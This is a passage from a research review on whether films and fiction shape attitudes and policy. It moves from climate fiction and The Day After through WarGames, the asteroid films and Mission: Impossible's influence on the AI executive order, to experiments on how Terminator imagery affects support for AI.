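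The other reports of action are less reliable. For many actions, at least half of those who credited the film after 15 months had said a year earlier that they were doing the same thing for another reason. Some may have started doing more of it in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that so many people began, for example, drying more of their washing on a rack months after seeing the film. They may instead have come to remember the film as their reason.

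### Climate fiction after a month

Randomised experiments avoid this problem, and one on short stories also found that the effects faded. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) recruited Americans whose views on climate change ranged from cautious to concerned, leaving out the alarmed and the dismissive. Participants read one of two climate stories or a story by David Foster Wallace. The climate stories were Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in an American West ruined by drought, and Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", a realistic present-day story about people avoiding the subject of climate change.

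The two climate stories had similar effects, which is surprising if the effects came from fear of a ruined future. Readers of either story became more worried than the control group. They also became more likely to expect global warming to harm them personally and to cause poverty and natural disasters. The effects were small, and a month later none was statistically significant. Some influence may have remained that the experiment could not detect.

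This seems to conflict with the Cologne experiment, in which false claims from a story still affected readers after two weeks. But the Cologne readers had picked up isolated claims that they had little reason to think about again. People often hear about climate change, and a month of news and conversation could easily return their worry to its usual level.

In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson argues that the experiment probably shows the minimum effect of climate fiction, because people usually read whole novels and also come across the subject in films and news. A novel might have a longer-lasting effect, but *The Age of Stupid* is an hour and a half long, and its effects on attitudes also faded.

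Concern can also be wasted on ineffective action. In an earlier survey of 161 readers of climate novels, *The Influence of Climate Fiction*, Schneider-Mayerson (2018) found that many readers came to associate climate change with intensely negative emotions, and that the value of their awareness depended on what they had heard elsewhere about effective action. One teacher in Texas said that Barbara Kingsolver's *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her values and priorities, and she switched to recyclable shopping bags. In the terms of Witte's model, she was trying to control the danger, but her choice would barely affect it. The Norwich viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* similarly wanted to act but did not know how.

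### Dystopian fiction and political violence

In dystopian fiction the danger is often a government, and the remedy is to overthrow it. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It’s the End of the World and They Know It*, tested how such stories affect political attitudes in three experiments. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. They found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politics or political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics, although critics had often assumed that dystopias do both.

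The stories present a terrifying threat, yet people did not respond with avoidance. This is consistent with Witte's model, which predicts avoidance only when people feel unable to do anything, because the participants' political efficacy had not fallen. Stories such as *The Hunger Games* also show a few brave people defying a tyranny, so they present a remedy along with the threat.

Witte counts angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, not danger. On that view, support for political violence could come from people who feel powerless as well as from people who feel able to change things. The results of Jones and Paris therefore do not refute the model, but they do not do much to support it either. A better test would be whether the people who justified violence felt more or less capable than the rest. People who approve of violence on a questionnaire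 may also never take part in it.

The model predicts whether frightened people will try to control a danger, but not which danger they will choose. Schneider-Mayerson also surveyed readers of Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife*, in which drought turns Americans into refugees within their own country. Bacigalupi wanted readers to sympathise with the refugees, and many did. But one reader, a cashier in Pennsylvania who described himself as very liberal, was frightened by what people without water might do to him to get his. Someone with that fear may support closing borders, which would be an attempt to control a danger, as the model predicts.

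### Repetition, conversation and something to do

Several stories might sustain an effect that would fade after one. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction* makes this case on the grounds that the effects of any single message are usually temporary. But the experiment it describes used one story per reader, so it did not test repetition. NAAEE, an environmental education association, describes a more encouraging study of college students who watched a climate documentary. Their motivation to act rose over the following eight weeks, though current events may have contributed. Repetition could also do harm, because Witte's model predicts more avoidance with each film if the films raise perceived threat but not efficacy.

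Talking about a film may help, but the evidence is indirect. People who discussed the issue around the broadcast of *The Day After* thought more about nuclear war, though they may have been more interested to begin with. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 ways of encouraging climate action on 7,624 people. Those that emphasised social relevance worked best for getting people to share news articles. Sharing an article is a real action, though a very easy one, and none of this research was a test of discussion after a film.

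The best evidence that it helps to give people something to do comes from a study of a comic book. Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned 151 pregnant women in waiting rooms to read a comic about climate change and pregnancy, read the same facts in a leaflet, or read nothing. In the comic, a pregnant woman learns about the risks from her doctor and then keeps her child away from them. Readers of the comic felt more able to protect themselves than readers of the leaflet, and were more likely to accept an offer to visit a website about a free air-quality app. The researchers measured these effects within minutes, and the comic also had pictures, which may have helped. Avoiding bad air for a day is also easier than helping to prevent climate change.

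Bieniek-Tobasco and colleagues recommend telling viewers what particular actions achieve and giving examples of success. Many early screenings of *The Age of Stupid* came with an "action pack" of brief suggestions, but neither the pack nor the film explained how to lobby a politician. Howell proposes going further and asking audiences to make public pledges, set goals and plan when and how to carry them out. Some viewers had already set themselves the goal of not flying, but nearly half of them still flew.

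## How films reach people in power

Surveys of film audiences weight every viewer equally, but a few viewers can sign treaties or order new weapons. If *The Day After* had changed only Ronald Reagan's mind, it could have mattered a great deal, but no poll would have detected the change.

A film might affect policy by giving an official who watches it a new worry or a question for the experts. Officials may also act because they expect the public to react to the film, whether or not the public does. Or the film may give officials a familiar way to illustrate a policy they are already preparing, which makes the policy easier to explain without changing it much.

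A film made a difference only if officials would otherwise have acted differently, or later. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 1983 without the film, so the evidence consists of when officials saw it, what was already under way, and what people wrote down at the time.

### Synthetic experiences

Officials have seldom lived through the crises they have to plan for. Daniel and Musgrave (2017), in *Synthetic experiences*, argue that fiction partly substitutes for that experience. They say a person absorbed in a story comes away with something like a memory of the event, a "synthetic experience", and may later use it to make sense of a real situation. Their main example is Tom Clancy, whose military thrillers were popular with officials under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Members of Congress also cited him in debates.

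Several scholars criticised the argument in a symposium in *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019). David Sylvan pointed out that officials may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him, which is the self-selection problem again. Valerie Hudson argued that a story can help win support for a policy only if most people in the room know it. Daniel and Musgrave replied that they had chosen senior security officials because sceptics would least expect fiction to influence them. This explains their choice of case but does not answer Sylvan's objection.

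Self-selection is less of a problem for films shown at Camp David, the president's country retreat. Reagan watched films there most weekends, so his choice of film is weak evidence of what he already believed.

### Reagan and The Day After

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before the broadcast. In his *Diary Entry* for that day, Reagan (1983) wrote that the film was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". He could not say whether it would help the "anti nukes". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

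The public reacted in much the same way a few weeks later, with a darker mood but unchanged views on policy. Gizmodo argues further that Reagan thought the film validated his tough policy towards the Soviet Union. The diary entry supports that reading at least as well as it supports the idea that the film changed his mind.

The larger claim is that the film helped to end the Cold War. Reagan did become more conciliatory. In January 1984 he gave a speech stressing the common interests of Americans and Russians, and in December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. According to a popular story, Reagan then sent Nicholas Meyer a telegram crediting the film, but Meyer has called this a myth.

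There are many other possible causes. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. He had proposed getting rid of the same class of missiles in 1981, and in March 1983 he had called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In early November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Soviet leaders genuinely feared an attack at the time, but American officials realised this only later.

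Then, on 18 November, Reagan's diary records a briefing on the American plans for nuclear war by his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the events they described resembled those in the film. The film may have made the briefing more vivid to him, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of the two.

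Reagan's actions after the broadcast do not suggest that the film quickly changed his mind. Three days after it aired, the Soviet Union walked out of the missile talks in Geneva to protest the new American missiles bound for Western Europe, as the page for Reagan's diary entry of 23 November records, but Reagan still deployed the missiles.

The film may have strengthened a horror of nuclear war that Reagan already felt, and that he still felt when a Soviet leader was willing to make a deal. That is easier to believe than the claim that the film helped end the Cold War. For that to be true, the film would have had to make Reagan readier to negotiate than the airliner, the exercise and the briefing would have made him on their own. His added readiness would also have had to affect the outcome, and there was no treaty until after Gorbachev, who wanted one too, came to power in 1985.

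### WarGames and the 1984 directive

*WarGames*, released the same year, is better evidence of a film's influence. In it, a teenager uses his home computer and a telephone line to break into the North American air defence command's computer, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened.

Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what followed. The next Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, Reagan put down his notes and asked whether anyone had seen the film. Nobody had, so he told them the plot, then asked Vessey whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought.

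Officials then wrote memos and studies, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* presents this as one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. The case is also an exception to Hudson's rule that a story must be widely known to be useful, because a president can get an answer by asking a general and doesn't have to persuade people with an allusion.

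Vessey could answer within a week because a few experts had worried about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned that people could break into networked computers from outside. Ware also advised the writers of *WarGames*. They doubted that anyone could dial into a military computer, but Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home. Their script in effect carried Ware's warning to the president, which official channels had failed to do for 16 years. Vessey passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and an old friend of Ware's.

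The official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, accounts for the directive without the film. Johnson (1999), in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, traces it to a long struggle over which agency should control the security of government communications. The Carter administration had leaned towards the Commerce Department. Reagan's people preferred the Defense Department, and a group of White House staff pushed hard for the NSA. Johnson says that Soviet eavesdropping inside the United States and poor security at the Moscow embassy strengthened their case. (Johnson adds the exposure of John Walker's spy ring, which can't have contributed, because Walker's arrest came in May 1985, eight months after the directive.)

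Other documents confirm that work had begun before the film. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in January 1981. In his 1984 directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, Reagan told agencies to continue efforts begun under a Carter directive of 1977. He named foreign intelligence services as the main threat, with terrorists and criminals as further possibilities, and did not mention teenagers. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD-113 on Security of Government Communications* describes another directive, which Reagan signed in November 1983 to protect senior officials' communications.

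One detail of NSDD-145 does match the film. Reagan wanted the new committees to focus first on computers connected to telecommunications systems, the weakness the teenager exploited. But Ware had described the same weakness in 1967, so the experts could have chosen this priority without the film.

*WarGames* most likely got the president interested and sped up the directive. The officials who wanted the NSA in charge had allies in the White House and a sympathetic administration, so they would probably have got a directive of some kind even if the president had never asked his question. The film was decisive only if, without that question, they would have lost or won much later. Memos from the summer of 1983 that cited the question would strengthen the case for the film's influence, especially if they showed that officials had previously shelved the subject.

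### Deep Impact, Armageddon and the search for asteroids

In 1998 Hollywood released *Deep Impact*, about a comet on course to hit the Earth, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid on course to hit it. In the same year NASA, the American space agency, committed to finding nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth. Given the order of events, the films can have played only a small part in that decision.

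| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1990–1992 | Congress asks NASA to study the danger, and astronomers propose a worldwide search called Spaceguard |
| July 1994 | Fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter, and a House committee backs a ten-year search for objects more than a kilometre wide |
| 1995 | A NASA working group reports on how to carry out the search |
| March 1998 | Astronomers announce that an asteroid might come very close to the Earth in 2028, then rule out a collision a day later |
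| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells a House subcommittee that it will find 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |
| July 1998 | NASA sets up an office to coordinate the search |

Astronomers had proposed much the same search six years before NASA made its commitment, so the goal did not come from the films. *Armageddon* had not yet opened by then, and *Deep Impact* had been out for 13 days. Agencies rarely decide on a ten-year programme that quickly, and the false alarm in March had already put asteroids in the news.

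The crash on Jupiter is a stronger candidate. Telescopes recorded dark scars in Jupiter's atmosphere, some as wide as the Earth, so politicians could see that such impacts still happen. The crash may also have encouraged studios to make asteroid films. If so, the films and the search partly share a cause, and they would probably have appeared at around the same time even if neither affected the other.

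The films could have made the difference if NASA had been about to leave the 1995 plan unfunded, despite the comet and the false alarm, but funded it because of the films' publicity. Internal budget papers from the spring of 1998 might show whether this happened. Either way, the films did not bring the search much money. NASA spent roughly $4 million a year on it for most of the next decade, while *Armageddon* alone cost about $140 million to make.

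There is stronger evidence that an older story had a small influence. Astronomers took the name Spaceguard from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973), in which governments start searching the sky after an asteroid devastates northern Italy.

### Biden and Mission: Impossible

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other measures, required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* that Biden and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend. In the film, a rogue AI sinks a submarine and kills the crew. Reed told Boak and O'Brien that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to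 worry about".

Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Fortune also quoted Reed's remark, but Reed had claimed less than that. He was joking, and he assumed that Biden was already concerned before seeing the film.

Boak and O'Brien also describe months of preparation, during which Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and he questioned technology executives and civil society groups about it several times. According to the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order built on earlier work that had led 15 companies to make voluntary safety commitments. The first of these companies made their commitments in July 2023, within days of the film's release, so the negotiations must have started before it reached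 cinemas. At the signing ceremony, Vice President Kamala Harris said their work on the subject began before generative AI had captured the world's attention (Biden, *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, 2023).

Biden had also seen demonstrations of real AI. Staff showed him fake images of himself and his dog, and software that can copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The order's guidance on labelling AI-generated content has more to do with these demonstrations than with the sinking of the submarine in the film.

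To credit the film with shaping the order, one would need to know when Biden saw it, which Boak and O'Brien do not report, and to find a provision that he added or strengthened afterwards, for example in a draft with his note in the margin. Without that evidence, the story is best understood as a film giving a familiar picture to a policy already in preparation. A journalist can explain a murderous AI in one sentence more easily than an order that covers testing standards, privacy, civil rights and workers' rights.

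Policies that depend on one person's signature can also be short-lived. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Reagan's computer directive lasted less than four years. Members of Congress objected to giving a spy agency authority over civilian computers, so Congress passed a law in 1987 that overrode the directive.

### The Pentagon's answer to A House of Dynamite

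Officials sometimes respond to a film because of how they expect others to react to it. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), American interceptors fail to stop a nuclear missile heading for Chicago. On 16 October 2025, shortly before the film reached Netflix, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency circulated an internal memo disputing this scenario. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the memo was meant to keep the agency's leaders from being "surprised" if the subject came up.

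In the memo, the agency mainly disputed the film's premise that an interceptor has roughly an even chance of hitting its target. It said this figure was based on older prototypes, and that its current interceptors had been 100% accurate in tests for more than a decade. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* points out that the past decade had included only three tests. An interceptor that worked half the time would pass three tests in a row one time in eight. Over 25 years the agency had run 20 such tests, in simplified conditions, and about half had failed.

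Noah Oppenheim, who wrote the film, told an interviewer that he and Bigelow "respectfully disagree" with the Pentagon, WDEF's *‘House Of Dynamite’ Writer After Pentagon Claims Inaccuracies* reports. They had consulted missile defence experts but not the Pentagon. Senator Edward Markey, a leading supporter of the nuclear freeze in the 1980s, also sided with the film. In a letter published by his office, he called it consistent with the public record and said he was surprised that the Pentagon disputed it.

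The Pentagon also used the film to argue for missile defence. In a passage quoted in NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal*, it said the story shows that deterrence can fail, "which reinforces the need for an active homeland missile defense system". Critics of missile defence could cite the same film as evidence that the interceptors are a waste of money.

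In *A Pod of Dynamite*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, Lewis and LaFoy (2025) expected the film to be many people's main reference point for missile defence for the next couple of years. That would make it the kind of shared story that Hudson thinks a policy argument needs, but it would be influential only if somebody changed a budget, a test schedule or a deployment because of it.

In November 2026, about a year after the film's release, Senate appropriators cut Trump's $17 billion request for Golden Dome, the missile shield he had ordered nine months before the film came out. The film does not seem to have caused the cut. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Republican-led committee objected to the administration's reliance on reconciliation, a special procedure outside the annual spending bills, to fund the shield.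 The committee thought this put the programme's success at risk. The film could have caused the cut only if the committee was hiding doubts about whether the interceptors work, and its wish to see the programme succeed suggests it was not.

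## How viewers set a story aside as fantasy

The Pentagon disputed *A House of Dynamite* with figures from its missile tests. Ordinary viewers who doubt a film rarely have such figures, so they rely on perceived realism, their own sense of whether the story could happen. Low perceived realism need not do harm, since a viewer can find *The Terminator* absurd and still listen to a computer scientist who warns about AI. It does harm if the viewer gives the scientist's warning less weight because it sounds like the film, which is discounting as fiction. Researchers have often tested whether people believe a story less when they know it is made up, but there is much less evidence on whether people then doubt a similar real warning.

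### What makes a film look impossible

Some implausible features of a story are part of the danger, while others are only part of the plot. In *The Terminator*, the killing machine reaches 1984 by time travel. A viewer can reject time travel and still think that a military AI like the film's Skynet might one day attack people, since it would not need a time machine to do so. In *The Day After Tomorrow*, the danger itself is impossible, because the northern hemisphere freezes within days. Viewers who reject that speed reject the catastrophe as shown, though they may still accept a slower version.

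Lone heroes and tidy endings may instead lead viewers to accept the danger but expect somebody to deal with it, as when a father walks through the storms to rescue his son or a young woman crushes the last robot in a factory press. This is guesswork, because no experiment seems to have varied time travel, heroes, speed or endings one at a time. *The Day After* has none of these features.

Viewers make allowances for what a film needs to sell tickets. *Science fiction fears?* (Hughes and Kitzinger, 2008) reports on 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales, who discussed genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. One participant pointed out that a film in which all the clones turned out to be nice would fail at the box office. Another giggled at extracts she had heard from a novel in which tiny robots struggle to get into a car, because the robots could have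 used the keyhole or the air vents.

An outlandish setting seems to make people more careful about what they take from a story. *Amazing Stories* (Horton, Rapp and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read stories containing true, false or neutral information, then took a general knowledge test. Participants used less of the false information when the story was unrealistic. Braasch, Blair and Kreuz, who study how readers pick up errors from fiction, call unrealistic settings only a "mildly effective" remedy. Perhaps people more easily remember that a claim came from a story when the story was strange. The Cologne kidnapping story, whose false claims stayed with readers, was realistic. But these experiments tested general knowledge, not warnings.

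Viewers can become absorbed in a story that isn't realistic. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, review some research in which realistic characters made audiences more involved and other research in which fantastical-looking characters did. They also argue that a story absorbs people less when it contradicts their own experience, because they may start to examine it critically. Until recently, few viewers had any experience of AI that a film could contradict.

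### The same story as fact or fiction

Green and Brock tested whether a story persuades readers less when it is labelled fiction, as it should if people discount stories for being made up. Their 97 students read an account of a murder at a shopping mall, some in narrow columns as a report from an Ohio newspaper and others as a short story from a fiction magazine. The two groups became equally absorbed and came away with similar beliefs about violence, psychiatric patients and justice.

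A notice in bold at the top of the first page named the source, but 32 of the 95 readers whose answers counted got the source wrong or said they did not know it. Among the 63 who got it right, those who thought the murder was fiction gave higher estimates of how often such stabbings happen. In a later experiment, Green and Brock told some readers that the story was a dream, but this made no difference.

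Readers know that fiction is less reliable than news. Appel and Malečkar (2012), in *The Influence of Paratext on Narrative Persuasion*, asked 135 students what they expected from news stories, fiction and "fake" stories, defined as untrue stories meant to deceive. On a five-point scale, the students rated the trustworthiness of news at 4.15 on average, fiction at 2.71 and fake stories at 1.70. But they expected fiction to absorb them most.

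In their main experiment, Appel and Malečkar gave 186 British adults either an unrelated story or a shortened version of the murder story with one of three introductions. Readers then rated how much they agreed that psychiatric patients are dangerous, which the murder story implies.

| What people read | Belief that patients are dangerous (1 to 7) | Absorption (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated story | 3.90 | 4.06 |
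| Murder story, introduced as fact | 4.79 | 4.41 |
| Murder story, introduced as fiction | 4.94 | 4.28 |
| Murder story, introduced as fake | 4.46 | 3.85 |

The small difference between the fact and fiction groups could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that calling the story fact probably made it at most about 0.3 points more persuasive than calling it fiction, whereas the fictional version added a full point. Calling the story fake reduced its influence, but readers who knew that the author had tried to deceive people still shifted their views a little over half as much as readers of the fiction. They were also less absorbed in the story, which may explain the smaller shift. The fake version was less persuasive than the factual one only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

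Later work on political subjects gave a similar result. In *Narratives' Impacts on Attitudes* (2021), people read stories about four controversial issues, either as news or as short fiction. The stories changed their attitudes, but the format made no detectable difference, either immediately or two days later. The format also didn't affect how much readers argued back.

*Fact versus fiction labeling* (2006), an earlier pair of experiments, suggests that fiction may persuade people as much as fact does because they question it less, even if they also trust it less. The researchers gave 392 students a speech, not a story, and described it as either a real event or a dramatic creation. Some students examined the speech more critically when they thought it was real, but they were not more persuaded by it.

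Films and programmes do not seem to need a serious purpose to persuade their audiences. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on film, television and radio stories and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between productions made mainly to entertain and those designed to inform or persuade. However, most of the experiments were about health or prejudice, and few measured how highly people prioritised an issue.

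Labelling a story as fact or fiction may matter more for attracting an audience than for persuading it. *Amazing but true* (2014) reports three studies in which readers preferred stories presented as non-fiction.

Labeling a story as fiction therefore does not noticeably reduce its power to persuade. This is these researchers' most direct test of whether people dismiss a danger merely because they met it in a made-up story, and the result counts against that idea. But readers of the murder story already knew that people sometimes stab strangers, and only had to believe that it happens more often than they had thought. Viewers of *The Terminator* would have to believe in something that has never happened. The results from Horton and colleagues suggest that a wildly implausible story could be less persuasive, whatever its label. None of these experiments tested how people respond to a real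 warning that resembles a story they know.

### Imagining a future and expecting it

Films may influence what people can picture more than what they believe. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish the futures a person can describe (imagination) from those the person thinks likely (expectation). They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student described a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and in a separate part of the interview said what they really expected.

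More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to describe. One pictured a world in flames, with humans fighting robots and the survivors living in small communities, and thought the image probably came from a film. The good futures were mostly less detailed, with better health care or a house that cooks and washes up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to the shortage of stories about good futures.

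Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up. Another student had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it.

Few students expected the future to look like the films. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated something true. One said films contained "a little bit of truth" but were "terribly amplified". Another first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided that things would not turn out that way.

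These answers complicate the availability heuristic, because the students could picture a machine uprising more easily than a good future, yet they thought a moderately good future more achievable. They may have discounted the uprising because their picture of it came from films. But Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of students who had grown up without such films, so the films could still have made an uprising seem more likely to these students.

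The British focus groups talked about science fiction in much the same way. Participants named more than 40 books and films, mostly as shorthand. They could say "Frankenstein" to mean greedy or reckless scientists without predicting monsters. About a third of the Budapest students used films this way, and one described a bad future by saying "Like the Matrix!" Vicsek and Pinter also cite later British work by Kitzinger (2010), in which most people did not treat films as a simple guide to what was likely to happen.

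Only one of the 20 British groups clearly confused films with reality. Its members had never heard of stem cell research, and they thought a human clone would be the same age as the original and would think and say the same things.

People may be less immune to films than they claim. Hughes and Kitzinger found that most participants presented themselves as intelligent viewers who could tell fact from fiction, but believed that films might sway children or less mature viewers. The researchers advise caution about such statements, which may show how people want to appear.

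Participants also discounted the dangers in films more than the benefits. They laughed at swarms of tiny robots but took fictional inventions seriously, pointing out that *Star Trek* had featured mobile phones long before they were common. They took a fictional danger more seriously when they could connect it with something real, such as the atomic bomb or thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Only one group, made up of Muslim women, had strong reservations about nanotechnology. Fictional machines that identify people on sight reminded them of the suspicion Muslims had faced since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

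### A hundred years away

Viewers can accept that a film contains some truth but feel no urgency because they place the danger too far ahead to need action now, which is known as temporal distancing. Someone who expects a machine uprising in 2175, for example, can take the idea seriously and still leave it to later generations. The Budapest students typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years ahead.

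The interviews may have encouraged students to place the danger far in the future, because Vicsek and Pinter asked how they imagined the next 50 to 100 years. The students typically went beyond that range, so the question probably doesn't fully explain their answers. But the interviews cannot show that films led students to place the danger there, since students who had never heard of Skynet might have done the same.

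The Norwich viewers who became less likely to expect climate change in their lifetimes may have been distancing it in this way, or they may have begun to doubt that it would happen at all.

Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who think a threat is distant will be less motivated to act, and that remote, dramatic dangers will draw attention away from present ones, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. The first concern is plausible, but experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer had almost no effect on what people did. Moving a danger from 150 years away to ten might have more effect than those experiments did.

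### After ChatGPT

Using AI gave the students something to compare with the films. In 2021–22, several had used only simple assistants such as Siri, which they did not regard as real AI. By 2024–25, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. The later group relied less on films to explain what they expected and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions by AI.

After using a chatbot, some students found the films less far-fetched because it could already talk so fluently, while others felt it had shown them how much the films exaggerated. In the first set of interviews, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but by the second set this assumption had largely disappeared. A film can therefore seem more or less realistic as technology changes.

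Vicsek and Pinter interviewed a different group of only 30 students in each period, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the groups. The later interviews ended in February 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

The British groups show that people can worry about a technology without much influence from fiction. They worried least about nanotechnology, which they knew mainly from films and books, and most about GM crops, which they knew mainly from the news. Their objections were about things like food, the countryside and the power of large companies.

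### Dismissing a real warning

Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble science fiction plots. They inferred this without testing it, as they did not show the students a real warning or compare one that sounded like a film with one that did not. Some of their evidence contradicts this, since most students thought there was a real problem behind the exaggeration.

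A few students in the interviews thought films were so negative about AI that they became more positive about it themselves. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect. But the students were reacting against films, not experts, and nobody had recorded their opinions before they saw the films.

One of the British participants came closer to discounting a real warning. The nickname "Frankenfoods" made her laugh because she pictured monster carrots chasing people down the street, and she thought much of the case against GM crops had been scaremongering. The comparison with fiction may have made the concern look ridiculous to her, or she may have already thought little of it and found the nickname a useful way to mock it. Other participants used the nickname without irony, and GM crops still worried the groups more than any other technology.

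Most Americans in the 2026 Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, even though that warning sounds much like *The Terminator*. The poll therefore doesn't suggest that people generally dismiss the danger either. It can't show whether more or fewer Americans would have been concerned without the films.

To test properly whether people discount a danger because it reminds them of fiction, researchers would have to give people the same expert warning with and without a reminder of a film, as experiments with *Terminator* images partly do. They would also have to ask how credible the warning was, how likely the danger seemed and when people expected it.

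## What AI films and Terminator images do to opinion of AI

Experiments with AI films and film images have mostly found small effects or none. Nearly all of them measured whether people support AI rather than whether they think it is dangerous. Someone can oppose AI because it may cost jobs yet find a machine uprising absurd, or take the uprising seriously and still want the research to continue. The studies therefore give a fair idea of whether reminders of *The Terminator* turn people against AI, but only hints about whether those reminders make a warning more or less believable.

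### Skynet beside a warning

A survey experiment from March 2020 comes closest to testing the Terminator frame, in which a warning about AI comes with the words, images or plot of the films. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI and randomly assigned each one of four texts and one of four sets of images.

One group read a text saying that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second read that it brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third read both texts, and a fourth read neither. For the images, one group saw everyday assistants (an Amazon speaker and the Siri logo), a second saw two real household robots, a third saw menacing AIs from films (the Skynet logo with a Terminator robot, and Ultron, the villain of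 a Marvel film), and a fourth saw no images.

People then said how far they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues counted support for a ban as opposition to AI and averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly in favour).

| Text | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
| --- | --- |
| AI will improve lives | 2.59 |
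| Both texts | 2.55 |
| Neither text | 2.50 |
| AI could end humanity | 2.41 |

Only the gap between the hopeful text and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The images had no significant effect on their own. If the images made no difference, chance would produce gaps as large as the observed ones about one time in four (p = 0.25).

But the effect of the images depended on the text beside them. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the warning and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful text and saw the everyday assistants. This gap of about half a point exaggerates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of 16 groups. With around 120 people in each group, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest averages nearly 0.3 points apart.

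It is more useful to compare people who read the same warning with and without the film images. By a rough calculation from the published figures, average support was about 2.5 among those who saw other images or none, so adding Skynet and Ultron lowered support by about a quarter of a point.

This is weak evidence against the idea that film images make people discount a warning as fiction. If they had done so here, support for AI should have been higher with the images than without them. However, seeing a metal skull may have made people dislike AI more without making them think the end of humanity was any more likely. The text also attributed the warning only to "some", not to a scientist whose credibility the images could have damaged.

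The experiment took place more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and participants saw only one sentence with two pictures. Bingaman and colleagues chose the film images because earlier research had found them common in media coverage of AI, but they may be less common elsewhere. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines and found more people than robots.

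### The words "killer robots"

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, has wondered whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quoted him and argued that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, usually for the worse.

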